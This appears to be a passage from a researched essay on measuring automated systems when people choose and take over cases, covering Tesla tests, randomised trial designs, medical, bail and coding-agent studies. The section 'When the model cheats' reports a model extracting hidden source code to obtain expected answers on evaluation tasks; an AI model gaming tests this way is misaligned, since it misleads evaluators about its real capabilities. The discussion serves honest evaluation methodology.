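Even with a 99% pass rate, the system failed 3.7 of the about 380 tests in each run, or one every 10 km. There could have been fewer takeovers than failures, since one takeover at a junction with lights might fail two tests. There could also have been more, because Tesla counts only takeovers within the predefined scenarios, so taking over for a pothole between two crosswalks doesn't change the score.

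The number of tests also overstates the evidence. In one group of results for rain, every count is a multiple of 16, including 1,808 intersections, 704 crosswalks and 160 roundabouts. This suggests that Tesla ran the same route 16 times and counted every mapped feature each time. If so, a crosswalk with nobody on it probably counted as a pass. Tesla's confidence intervals treat the tests as independent, but many are repeat visits to the same places. In one group of daytime results, apparently from a single city, the system failed 58 of 291 bus-lane tests, a pass rate of only 80%. Those tests probably come from a few bus lanes that the car met repeatedly.

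Fixed routes allow a fairer comparison between weather conditions. Across the groups combined, the system passed 98.0% of traffic-light tests in rain, slightly above its overall rate. If a driver had taken over during a test because of the rain, it would have counted as a failure, rather than the difficult stretch being counted as manual driving. But if the team postponed runs in heavy rain, some selection remains.

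Tesla chose the routes for their many difficult situations and says that they don't represent driving in general, so an evaluator can't turn the pass rate into a failure rate for European roads. Tesla also says that it did not train the system on these routes, but engineers who see the same failures for six months may still choose the software changes that fix them. An outside body could prevent this by drawing new routes at random once the software is final. It could also have people drive those routes, with the same scoring, to provide a human baseline.

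Like a disengagement count, the pass rate depends on how readily the safety driver takes over. Tesla reports no safety-critical events, but the drivers were there to step in before one could develop. The distance driven is also far shorter than the 793,000 miles of Tesla's European engineering tests, which were already too few to show much about severe crashes. Simulating what the car would have done after each takeover would be more informative, because it could distinguish failures that would have put the car in a bus lane from those that would have ended in a collision.

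## Randomising access to automation or the handover itself

Fixed routes address the non-random allocation of control only on roads the evaluator has picked, whereas random assignment can address it in ordinary use. An evaluator can randomise four different things, each of which yields an estimate of a different quantity.

| Design | What chance decides | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
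| Availability trial | Whether automation is available for a whole trip, shift or patient | The effect of making automation available |
| Encouragement trial | Who gets a reminder or a free month | The effect of use on cases where the nudge changed the decision |
| Random audit | Which handed-over cases both parties answer | The automation's all-case error rate |
| Threshold trial | Who handles cases close to the handover threshold | The effect of handing over a borderline case |

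Availability and encouragement trials leave interception in place, so they measure the team. The audit measures the automation alone.

### Making automation available at random

Suppose a car company tosses a coin at the start of each trip to decide whether its driving system is available. Drivers use the system on 60% of the trips where it is available and drive by hand on all the rest. The company counts 8 harms per 1,000 trips when the system is available and 10 per 1,000 when it is not.

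An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to one condition with everyone assigned to the other, whatever they then did. It includes the 40% of trips on which drivers had the system but left it off. The result is 8 − 10, or −2 harms per 1,000 trips. A regulator deciding whether to allow the system needs this figure, because drivers will also leave it off some of the time after approval.

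Comparing the trips on which drivers used the system with those on which they didn't brings back the allocation problem that the coin toss removed. Suppose 1,000 trips in the available group include 600 automated ones with 2 harms and 400 manual ones, mostly in bad weather, with 6. The automated trips then have 3.3 harms per 1,000 and the manual trips 15, but some of that difference may be due to the weather.

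The unavailable group shows how to do better. It contains the same mixture of trips on average, so about 400 in every 1,000 are ones on which the driver would have left the system off anyway. Those account for 6 of the group's 10 harms, which leaves 4 on the other 600. Automation therefore cut the harms on those 600 trips from 4 to 2, a reduction of 3.3 per 1,000. The shortcut is to divide the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in use between the groups:

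−2 / (0.6 − 0) = −3.3 harms per 1,000 trips on which drivers used the system

This calculation needs four assumptions:

1. The groups contain the same kinds of trips. If drivers cancel long night drives whenever the system is unavailable, they don't.
2. Nobody in the unavailable group uses the system. If some do, the evaluator must subtract their share from the 60%.
3. Availability affects harm only through use. A driver who has lost practice may drive worse on her manual trips, and the division would wrongly charge those extra harms to the automated ones.
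4. The assignment of one trip doesn't affect what happens on another.

If the third assumption fails, the −3.3 is no longer correct, but the −2 still is, because it includes any harm that having the system available causes on manual trips. Even when all four assumptions hold, the −3.3 applies only to trips on which drivers chose to use the system, and on those trips they were watching it. It gives no estimate for the 400 trips in bad weather.

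The study by Cooper and colleagues was a small availability trial of this kind, in which commuters had to leave automation off on one random day a week. With 30 drivers, it could measure fatigue but not crashes. Trials of AI coding tools have applied the same idea to programming tasks.

### Encouraging use at random

A company can't easily take the system away from owners who have paid for it, but it can remind a random half of them to use it. Suppose the reminders raise use from 30% to 50% of trips and harms fall from 9.0 to 8.33 per 1,000. The intention-to-treat effect of a reminder is −0.67, and dividing this by the 20-point difference in use again gives −3.3.

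This time the −3.3 applies only to the trips on which the reminder changed the driver's decision. Drivers who need a reminder may be reluctant users, and they may try the system on their easiest trips first. The calculation also assumes that the reminder doesn't lead anyone to use the system less, and that a message about automated driving doesn't make people drive more carefully by hand.

The encouragement trial needs far more data than the availability trial. Statisticians usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. At that power, the availability trial would need about 35,000 trips per group to detect the fall from 10 to 8. The encouragement trial would need about 300,000 per group, because the same benefit reaches only a fifth of the trips.

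### Auditing a tenth of the handed-over scans

In the hospital example, the program makes 11.6 errors on the 780 scans it keeps and would misread 36.4 of the 220 that go to the radiologist. Running the program on all 220 would take almost no effort, but finding out which of its answers are right may take an expert panel or a year of follow-up. The hospital can check its answers on 22 of those scans, chosen at random.

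Each audited scan had a one in ten chance of selection, so it counts as ten scans. On average, the program will misread 3.64 of the 22 audited scans, which gives 36.4 errors after weighting. Adding the 11.6 errors on the scans the program kept gives 48 errors in 1,000 scans, which is the correct all-case error rate of 4.8%.

The estimate from a single audit can be far from 4.8%, because the sample would usually contain between 1 and 7 errors, giving an estimate anywhere from 2.2% to 8.2%. If the hospital found 4 errors, it would report 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% to 10%. That interval is wide, but much narrower than the range of 1.2% to 23.2% that the hospital had without an audit. Repeating the audit on ten batches would usually bring the estimate to within about one percentage point of 4.8%.

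The radiologist's all-case error rate is harder to audit because she makes fewer errors on the scans she doesn't normally see. She would misread 5.8 of the program's 780 scans. If she read a random 78 of them, there is a more than even chance that she would make no errors, and the estimate of her all-case rate would then be 1.8%, below the true 2.4%. With one error, the estimate would be 2.8%. She should also read the audited scans among her ordinary ones, without knowing which they are, because she may otherwise take extra care.

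Palomba and colleagues reject a related method for programs that decline to answer some cases, because it assumes that the program declines partly at random. They call this impractical for deferring systems. An audit avoids this objection because the hospital keeps its deferral rule and randomises only the checking.

### Randomising only near the threshold

The regression discontinuity design depends on extending two fitted lines to a fixed threshold. If the hospital instead randomly assigns scans with confidence between, say, 90% and 98% to the program or the radiologist, it can compare the two directly across that whole band. Scans above 98% still go to the program, and those below 90% to the radiologist.

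Statisticians call this a tie-breaker design. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, worked out how much it helps. Let Δ be the share of cases that the evaluator randomises. Relative to a fixed threshold, the precision obtained from the same number of cases rises by a factor of

1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

Randomising a fifth of the cases gives the same precision as having 1.24 times as many cases with no randomisation. Randomising half is equivalent to having 2.3 times as many, and randomising all of them to having four times as many. A very narrow randomised band therefore adds little precision, though it still removes the need to extend the lines. These figures assume that outcomes change in a straight line with the score and that half the cases go each way, but hospitals seldom hand over half their cases. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker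 designs* (2022) finds that when the split is uneven, moving away from the usual probabilities of 0%, 50% and 100% has strong advantages.

Owen and Varian use the Lanarkshire milk experiment, which the statistician Student described in 1931, to show what goes wrong without randomisation. Researchers wanted to know whether a daily ration of milk improved schoolchildren's health. Some schools gave the milk to the children who seemed to need it most, which may have been kind but badly damaged the comparison. Randomising only among children with middling need would have been a reasonable compromise.

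*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used a fixed alert threshold to study a program that predicts which inpatients will get worse. According to The Hospitalist, the study covered 9,938 patients at Stanford University Hospital, and a score of 65 out of 100 triggered an alert. This Week Health's summary reports a fall of 10.4 percentage points in escalations such as transfers to intensive care. That estimate applies to patients with scores near 65. If the hospital had sent alerts at random for scores from 60 to 70, the estimate could have covered a wider group and depended less on the shape of the lines fitted to the data on either side of the threshold.

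### MASAI: assigning women to AI-supported screening

PRAIM let radiologists choose when to use AI, whereas MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, randomised its use. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women in equal proportions to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The analysis excluded 19 of them.

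In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram's risk and used the score to send it to one radiologist or two. It also marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University. MASAI is therefore an availability trial of a whole procedure that includes a non-random handover. The program's triage can't bias the comparison between the groups, because the AI group includes all the women whose mammograms it triaged, whether to one radiologist or two.

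The main outcome was interval cancer, a cancer that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Tracking it reveals many of the tumours that nobody noticed at screening and that PRAIM could not count.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
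| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided that AI-supported screening could be up to 20% worse and still count as "non-inferior". The upper end of the interval is 18% worse, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because chance could easily produce the difference between roughly 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other.

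The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it came with only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The sensitivities and interval cancer counts imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, a difference of some 80. Some of the extra tumours would probably have been found at the next screening round, and others might never have caused symptoms. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish between the two groups.

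MASAI supports replacing standard double reading with this procedure, particularly since it also reduced the radiologists' workload. It doesn't estimate how the program would perform without radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also can't separate the benefit of the triage from the benefit of the marks on the images. That would require a third group with only the triage or only the marks.

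### A risk score that judges saw at random

Bail is harder to study than screening because the judge's decision hides part of the outcome. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or demands cash bail. A risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to predict missed court dates and new crimes. A fixed formula then recommends one of the two options. In each of 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge had a 50% chance of seeing the recommendation.

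The software produced a recommendation in every case, seen or not. The counts come from the paper's 2024 preprint.

| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Cases, judge didn't see it | Cases, judge saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Signature | 510 | 543 |
| Signature | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Seeing the recommendation lowered disagreement from 30.1% to 24.5% of cases. It hardly changed how often the judge demanded cash bail, which was about 25% in both groups.

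Whether the decisions improved depends on two kinds of error: releasing someone on a signature who is then arrested again, which court records show, and demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble, which no record shows. Random assignment still lets the researchers calculate the change in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for every 100 people the judge alone releases 60 who stay out of trouble and 15 who don't, and the judge with the score releases 62 and 14. Wrong releases fall by 1. On average, both groups contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble, so releasing 2 more of them on a signature means 2 fewer face unnecessary bail. Total errors fall by 3 per 100, although nobody knows how many people faced unnecessary bail in either group.

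In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between judges with the AI and judges alone, in either kind of error or in the total. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider literature and concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

A judge decided every case, so there was no group in which the AI decided alone. When the score recommended release but the judge demanded bail, nobody could observe how the person would have behaved if released on a signature. The researchers could therefore only estimate a range for the AI's error rate relative to the judge's. The range was narrow enough to show that following the score automatically would lead to more unnecessary bail. They got a similar result for Llama 3, a 2024 language model given the same information.

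Their abstract says that replacing the judge with an algorithm gives worse decisions, which is a stronger claim than the overall result supports. They found the judge clearly preferable to the score only if one unnecessary bail decision counts as at least as bad as 1.78 wrong releases. If the two errors count equally, the test doesn't show which is better. The score also recommended cash bail more often, in 36% of cases compared with the judge's 25%. These results don't contradict the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues estimated for New York, because they compared an algorithm with judges at equal jailing rates. The Wisconsin results are also interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial.

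### How many miles a crash trial needs

Major collisions are much rarer than cancers or new arrests. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of miles each group needs is

7.85 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two collision rates per mile. For manually driven Teslas with active safety features, the 2025 rate was 0.51 per million miles, and a 20% fall would bring that to 0.408. The formula then gives about 700 million miles per group, in which one group would have around 350 major collisions and the other around 280.

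| True effect on miles with the system on | How much the system is on | Miles per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% fewer collisions | All miles in one group, none in the other | 90 million |
| 20% fewer | All miles in one group, none in the other | 700 million |
| 20% fewer | 60% of miles in one group, none in the other | 2 billion |
| 20% fewer | 30% of miles in one group, 10% in the other | 18 billion |

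The third row is an availability trial with realistic use, and the fourth is an encouragement trial. Both assume that the miles people choose to automate are otherwise of average risk. If those miles are easier than average, the trials would need to be larger still.

No university could run these trials. Thirty commuters each driving 12,000 miles a year would need almost 2,000 years to cover 700 million miles. Tesla, by contrast, recorded about 27 billion miles in North America in 2025, counting FSD (Supervised) and manual driving with active safety features. An availability trial with 2 billion miles per group would need about 15% of those miles. The encouragement trial in the last row would need more miles than the whole fleet drives in a year.

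Tesla could randomise whole cars instead of trips with almost no loss of precision, because at these rates a car driving 12,000 miles a year has a major collision about once in 160 years. Tesla already controls which features each car can run, so it could run such a trial.

A trial could be smaller if it counted an event more common than major collisions. If the event were 100 times as frequent, the trial would need about 7 million miles per group to detect a 20% fall. Collisions too mild to fire an airbag would be less likely to mislead than activations of automatic emergency braking alone. Tesla reports 74% to 84% fewer activations with FSD (Supervised) than with manual driving, but software that brakes early will set off the emergency system less often whether or not it prevents crashes.

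### Cases too dangerous to randomise

Randomising the handover of every case can do harm. If the hospital assigned all 1,000 scans by coin toss, the program would read about 100 hard ones, and the expected number of errors would rise from 29.8 to 36. The random audit adds no errors, because the radiologist's reading still decides the patient's treatment. This is a good reason to prefer an audit whenever the program can answer a case without acting on it.

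A car can't do that, so drivers in an availability trial must stay free to take over at any moment. MASAI and the Wisconsin trial likewise randomised the help that radiologists and judges received, and left them responsible for the decisions.

Withholding automation can also be unethical if there is already good evidence that it prevents deaths. For supervised driving, the evidence is weak enough to justify a trial, because the comparison depends so much on unmeasured conditions and on the attribution window. An independent committee should still review the results as they come in and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

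The trial will have to exclude some conditions. If a company disables the system in snow for both groups, the result applies only to driving without snow. If snow makes up 2% of miles, it may still account for far more than 2% of crashes, so the share of miles would understate what the trial leaves out. The evaluator can assess excluded conditions only through simulation, closed-track tests and worst-case bounds.

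### Spillover and changed behaviour

Spillover occurs when the assignment of one case affects the outcome of another. In Wisconsin, the same judge decided cases with and without the score. If she learned from the score which records to worry about, her decisions without it would have become more like those with it, hiding part of any effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to limit this risk by using only first-arrest cases, and they cite an earlier analysis that found no sign of spillover.

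Driving skills carry over in the same way. A driver who has the system on Monday may be out of practice on Tuesday, so assigning trips at random would miss harm that builds up over months. Assigning each driver to one condition for a year would capture it. In hospitals, the natural unit to randomise may be a whole clinic, because when a radiologist reads scans from both groups, sending her more from one leaves her less time for the other. But randomising 20 clinics gives much less precise results than randomising 20,000 patients, since patients at one clinic share staff and equipment.

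People also change how much they use the machine. If owners with the system drive 20% more because driving is less tiring, a 10% fall in collisions per mile would come with an 8% rise in collisions per owner, so the trial should report both rates. Supervisors who know they are being studied may watch closely during the first weeks and relax later, so a short trial could overstate the team's safety.

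Software updates create a less obvious spillover. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) points out that existing threshold designs assume a fixed model and a fixed threshold, although hospitals routinely update both. If a hospital retrains its model on this month's patients, their results affect which of next month's patients cross the threshold. An evaluator can freeze the software during the trial, which is simplest but may deny people a known improvement. Otherwise, the company should release each update to both groups on the same day and record which version handled each case.

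## Measuring AI agents that people interrupt and choose tasks for

An AI agent is a program that uses tools to carry out tasks, for example by editing files and running code. People give an agent some tasks and keep others, approve or refuse its steps, and correct it when a run goes wrong. This allocation and interception distort its success rate, as they distort a car's crash rate. Nobody can restore the conditions of a drive and repeat it, but an evaluator can usually restore a software project to its earlier state and run the agent again without help.

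### Two hundred tasks

Suppose a programmer has 200 tasks and delegates 100 of them to an agent. The agent completes 70 on its own and another 20 after she helps it, and fails on the other 10. Its success rate depends on how the evaluator treats the 20 helped runs.

| Treatment of the 20 helped runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Discard them | 70 / 80 | 87.5% |
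| Count them as successes | 90 / 100 | 90% |

The 90% is the success rate of the programmer and the agent together on the tasks she delegates. A manager can use it to plan similar work with similar supervision, but also needs to know how long the programmer spends helping. If each rescue took her two hours and she could have done the whole task herself in three, the 20 extra successes saved her only 20 hours.

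The agent's unaided success rate on those tasks is 70% if every run that got help would otherwise have failed. Some of those runs might have succeeded without help, so the true rate could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The same uncertainty arises when a person takes over from a self-driving car.

Discarding the helped runs assumes that, without help, they would have gone about as well as the rest. Programmers often step in because a run is going badly, so discarding these runs removes many of the likely failures. In this example, the result is only 2.5 points lower than it would be if the agent got full credit for every rescue.

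None of the three rates covers the 100 tasks the programmer kept. If the agent would complete only 10 of those, and would have failed on its own at the 20 tasks she helped with, its unaided success rate on all 200 tasks is 80 out of 200, or 40%. The bias formula gives the same answer. She kept half the tasks, and the agent's success rate on them is 60 points lower, so the 70% is 30 points too high. Without assumptions about the kept tasks and the helped runs, the rate could be anywhere from 35% to 95%.

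### METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an availability trial of AI coding tools run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

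The researchers had the developers define the tasks before the toss because AI can change how people divide their work. A developer might split the same work into more pieces, or accept longer code that does nothing extra. Counting finished pieces or lines of code would then show a gain that didn't exist, so the researchers measured the time each task took.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have long since surpassed these, so the 19% is now a historical result.

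This was an intention-to-treat analysis, since developers could leave the AI off when it was allowed. In the labelled screen recordings, developers prompted no AI model in about 16% of AI-allowed tasks, and they used AI in 3 of 54 tasks where it was forbidden. Dividing the estimated effect by the difference in AI use between the two groups of tasks, as in the availability trial, would raise the slowdown to about 25%. The correction should probably be smaller, because developers also used AI autocompletion on most AI-allowed tasks.

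Unfinished work seems to have made little difference to the slowdown. Developers failed to complete 7 tasks with AI forbidden and 6 with AI allowed. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because a task proved too hard. Among developers who finished all their committed tasks, the slowdown was 21%.

Recruitment was harder to check. Developers who rely heavily on AI may have refused to join because they would have had to work without it on half their tasks. Nobody gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant later said it would probably keep them out of future trials.

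### Tasks that developers withheld

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. METR (2026) explained in a February post why it was changing the design. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. More developers also declined to take part, probably partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

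The coin toss is still fair for the tasks that developers submit, but they withhold the tasks on which AI would help most, so the trial underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI would save 5% of the time on 80 of them and 80% on the other 20. Across all 100 tasks, AI would save 20% of the time. If the developer withholds the 20 tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will find a saving of only 5%.

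The same preference can bias a usage log in the opposite direction. A developer who gives AI the tasks it does well raises its success rate in the log, but if she keeps those tasks out of a trial, she lowers the trial's estimate of AI's benefit. An evaluator should therefore find out when people chose the tasks before deciding which way the result is biased.

In the second trial, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures are likely lower bounds on the true benefit but provide only very weak evidence of its size.

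This conclusion is only likely, because the trial had other faults. Some developers were less inclined to finish tasks on which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the trial would also understate AI's benefit. But developers also reported differences in the quality of the finished work, such as how many tests they wrote. If they did less thorough work with AI, the trial would overstate the time saved. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

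*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a speedup of about 20%. The paper deliberately uses values that favour a high speedup and does not present the result as a best guess. The result is more useful as an indication of how far selection could have moved the experiment's estimate.

### Designs that avoid the refusals

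METR considered several alternative designs. If each developer were assigned to use AI for everything or for nothing, they would have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade people to accept random assignment. METR could also give everyone the same task, as many earlier studies did, so that nobody chooses what to work on.

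METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this last design. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with having none. The result also comes from a single task and may not hold for others.

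Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but much less reliable. The developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews that METR used in a review of the company. AI has improved so much since early 2025 that a large gain is plausible, but the employees had no measured baseline to compare against. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusions.

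### Approvals and interruptions

Usage logs cover far more people than trials do, and they show how users supervise agents in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

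Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

These figures don't mean that the agent performed worse for experienced users. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one before the agent takes it, so she has less need to interrupt, and counting only interruptions leaves out those refusals. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks. And people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it before their 750th session, so part of the difference may come from which users remained.

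Interruptions, like disengagements, happen for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The user had enough help to carry on alone in another 7%, and the requirements had changed in 5%. Counting every interrupted run as a failure would therefore make the agent look worse than it is.

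Counting only interruptions would overstate what the agent can do without a person, because the agent also stops to ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Such a count would treat an uninterrupted run as unaided even if the user had chosen between two designs for the agent.

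Rates per step can also make help seem rarer than it is. If users interrupt 9% of turns, independently of one another, a task with ten turns has a 61% chance of at least one interruption. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. At that rate, a task with 20 prompts has a 46% chance of at least one refusal. Interruptions and refusals probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would lower both chances, but an evaluator still needs the share of tasks that received help, not the share of steps.

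Anthropic suggested, based on the 97% approval figure, that manual review can become a habit. It has since made auto mode, which prompts users less, the default on several plans, so the approval figures from early 2026 describe an older version of the product. Anthropic also reports that auto-mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Some of that difference may come from which users chose auto mode. Counting pull requests also has the weakness that Becker and colleagues avoided by measuring time on fixed tasks.

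Anthropic's internal data are more informative because they track both how often people intervened and how often the agent succeeded. From August to December 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on employees' most difficult tasks doubled. As with Tesla's falling collisions and disengagements, the two trends together are decent evidence of a better agent, as long as the "most difficult" tasks didn't become easier. Anthropic used Claude to classify the difficulty and success of these sessions, so a change in how Claude judged them could account for part of the trend.

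Privacy rules also kept the researchers from reading the underlying user data, which limited how far they could check Claude's classifications. In a later usage study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but even a sample of that size contains no results for tasks that users kept for themselves.

### OpenAI's successful tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks their agents did in the previous six months. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need for the task, and the agent may have taken more or less time.

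The success rate on these tasks could therefore be much higher than the unaided rate. Suppose agents completed 80 of 100 such tasks and people intervened in 45 of those 80. The agents would then have completed only 35 tasks on their own. Their unaided rate would be higher than 35% if some of the interventions were unnecessary, perhaps because a researcher had changed her mind about what she wanted.

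OpenAI found that success rates generally rose from January to July. It grouped tasks by estimated length, so a shift towards short tasks cannot explain the whole rise. But two tasks that would each take a person six hours can differ greatly in difficulty. Over the year, researchers also gave the agents more technical troubleshooting and experiment monitoring. High-level planning remained a very small part of the agents' work, so the success rates show little about how well the agents would plan research.

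OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 60 of 100 tasks were clear successes, 20 were clear failures and 20 were uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones would give a success rate of 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The reported rate would probably be too high if researchers tended to abandon failing tasks without recording how they ended.

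### When the model cheats

An evaluator may have to decide what to do with disputed runs even when no person helps the model. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

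| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The three treatments are the same as for the programmer's 20 helped runs, but here the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its informative long tasks. That estimate depended on fitting a curve through the remaining tasks, which is why its interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

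METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is a sensible default, because the model did not do the task it was set, but it may understate what the model can do. A model that found a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. To find out, the evaluator would have to remove the shortcut and run the model again. For a run in which a person helped the model, the equivalent is to repeat the run without the help.

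### What to report about an agent

Anyone who publishes an agent's success rate should also report the following:

1. How people chose the tasks. The report should give the number of tasks they kept as well as the number they delegated, and their reasons. If they chose the tasks after seeing how the agent did on similar ones, it should state that too.
2. What help the agent received. This includes corrections, refused steps, answers to its questions and work that a person finished, along with the time people spent. The success rate should appear twice, with helped runs counted as successes and as failures.
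3. Which runs the evaluator discarded, and why. It is best to fix the rules before looking at any results. If a run crashed because of a network fault, for example, the evaluator should repeat it or report the success rate with and without it.
4. How the agent did alone on a random sample of all the tasks, including those that people kept.

The programmer could draw a random sample of 40 of her 200 tasks and run the agent on them in a separate copy of the project, where its mistakes can't affect her real work. If it completed 16, its estimated success rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 55%. She could get a more precise estimate by sampling only the tasks she kept, because she already knows how most of the others went. If the agent completed 4 of 40 kept tasks, its estimated success rate on all 200 would be 40%, with an interval from about 37% to 47%, assuming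 the 20 runs she helped with would have failed without her. She could check that by repeating those 20 without help.

An agent may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, so several attempts at each task would give a better estimate. The evaluator must also decide in advance what happens when the agent asks a question and nobody is there to answer. She could count the run as a failure, or tell the agent to choose for itself and continue. The second option is closer to unsupervised use.

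The agent needs written instructions before it can try the tasks the programmer kept, and she may never have written any because she planned to do the work herself. If she writes them after finishing a task, she may give away part of the solution. The test would be fairer if she wrote brief instructions for all 200 tasks before deciding which ones to delegate.

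## Judging whether supervised results justify removing the supervisor

Even if an evaluator corrects perfectly for case mix, the human error rate still comes from people who share the work with a machine. Sharing the work can change how well they drive or read scans, so their record on handed-over cases may not match what they would achieve alone. A company that uses that record as its human baseline may decide its software is ready to work unsupervised, when the software has only outperformed people who had to take over partway through.

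### What a takeover costs the driver

In a Level 3 car, the driver may look away from the road until the car issues a takeover request. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these requests. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An analysis of 520 cases that they cite found an average of 2.72 seconds, though averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers give a shorter average of 1.14 seconds. They warn that results from real cars and simulators can differ substantially.

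The driver at the roadworks took the wheel 40 metres from the first cone. If the car had instead warned her to take over at that point, and she had needed 2.72 seconds to respond, she would have travelled 72 metres before braking or steering. Some drivers need far longer than the average, so a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for them.

Heavier traffic lengthens the delay. In one experiment from the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic.

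How well people drive after a request to take over also depends on how much warning they get. With too little time, they tend to overreact. More time helps up to a point, after which it makes little difference, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues describe this pattern but don't estimate its size. Two manufacturers with equally good drivers could therefore have different crash rates after handovers because one's cars give earlier warnings.

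### Fewer errors, less attention

A Level 2 driver often gets no request to take over and has to notice the problem herself. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the monotony of supervising can make people less attentive, and many drivers trust the technology too much. The loss of manual skill that Bainbridge described would worsen both problems over months or years.

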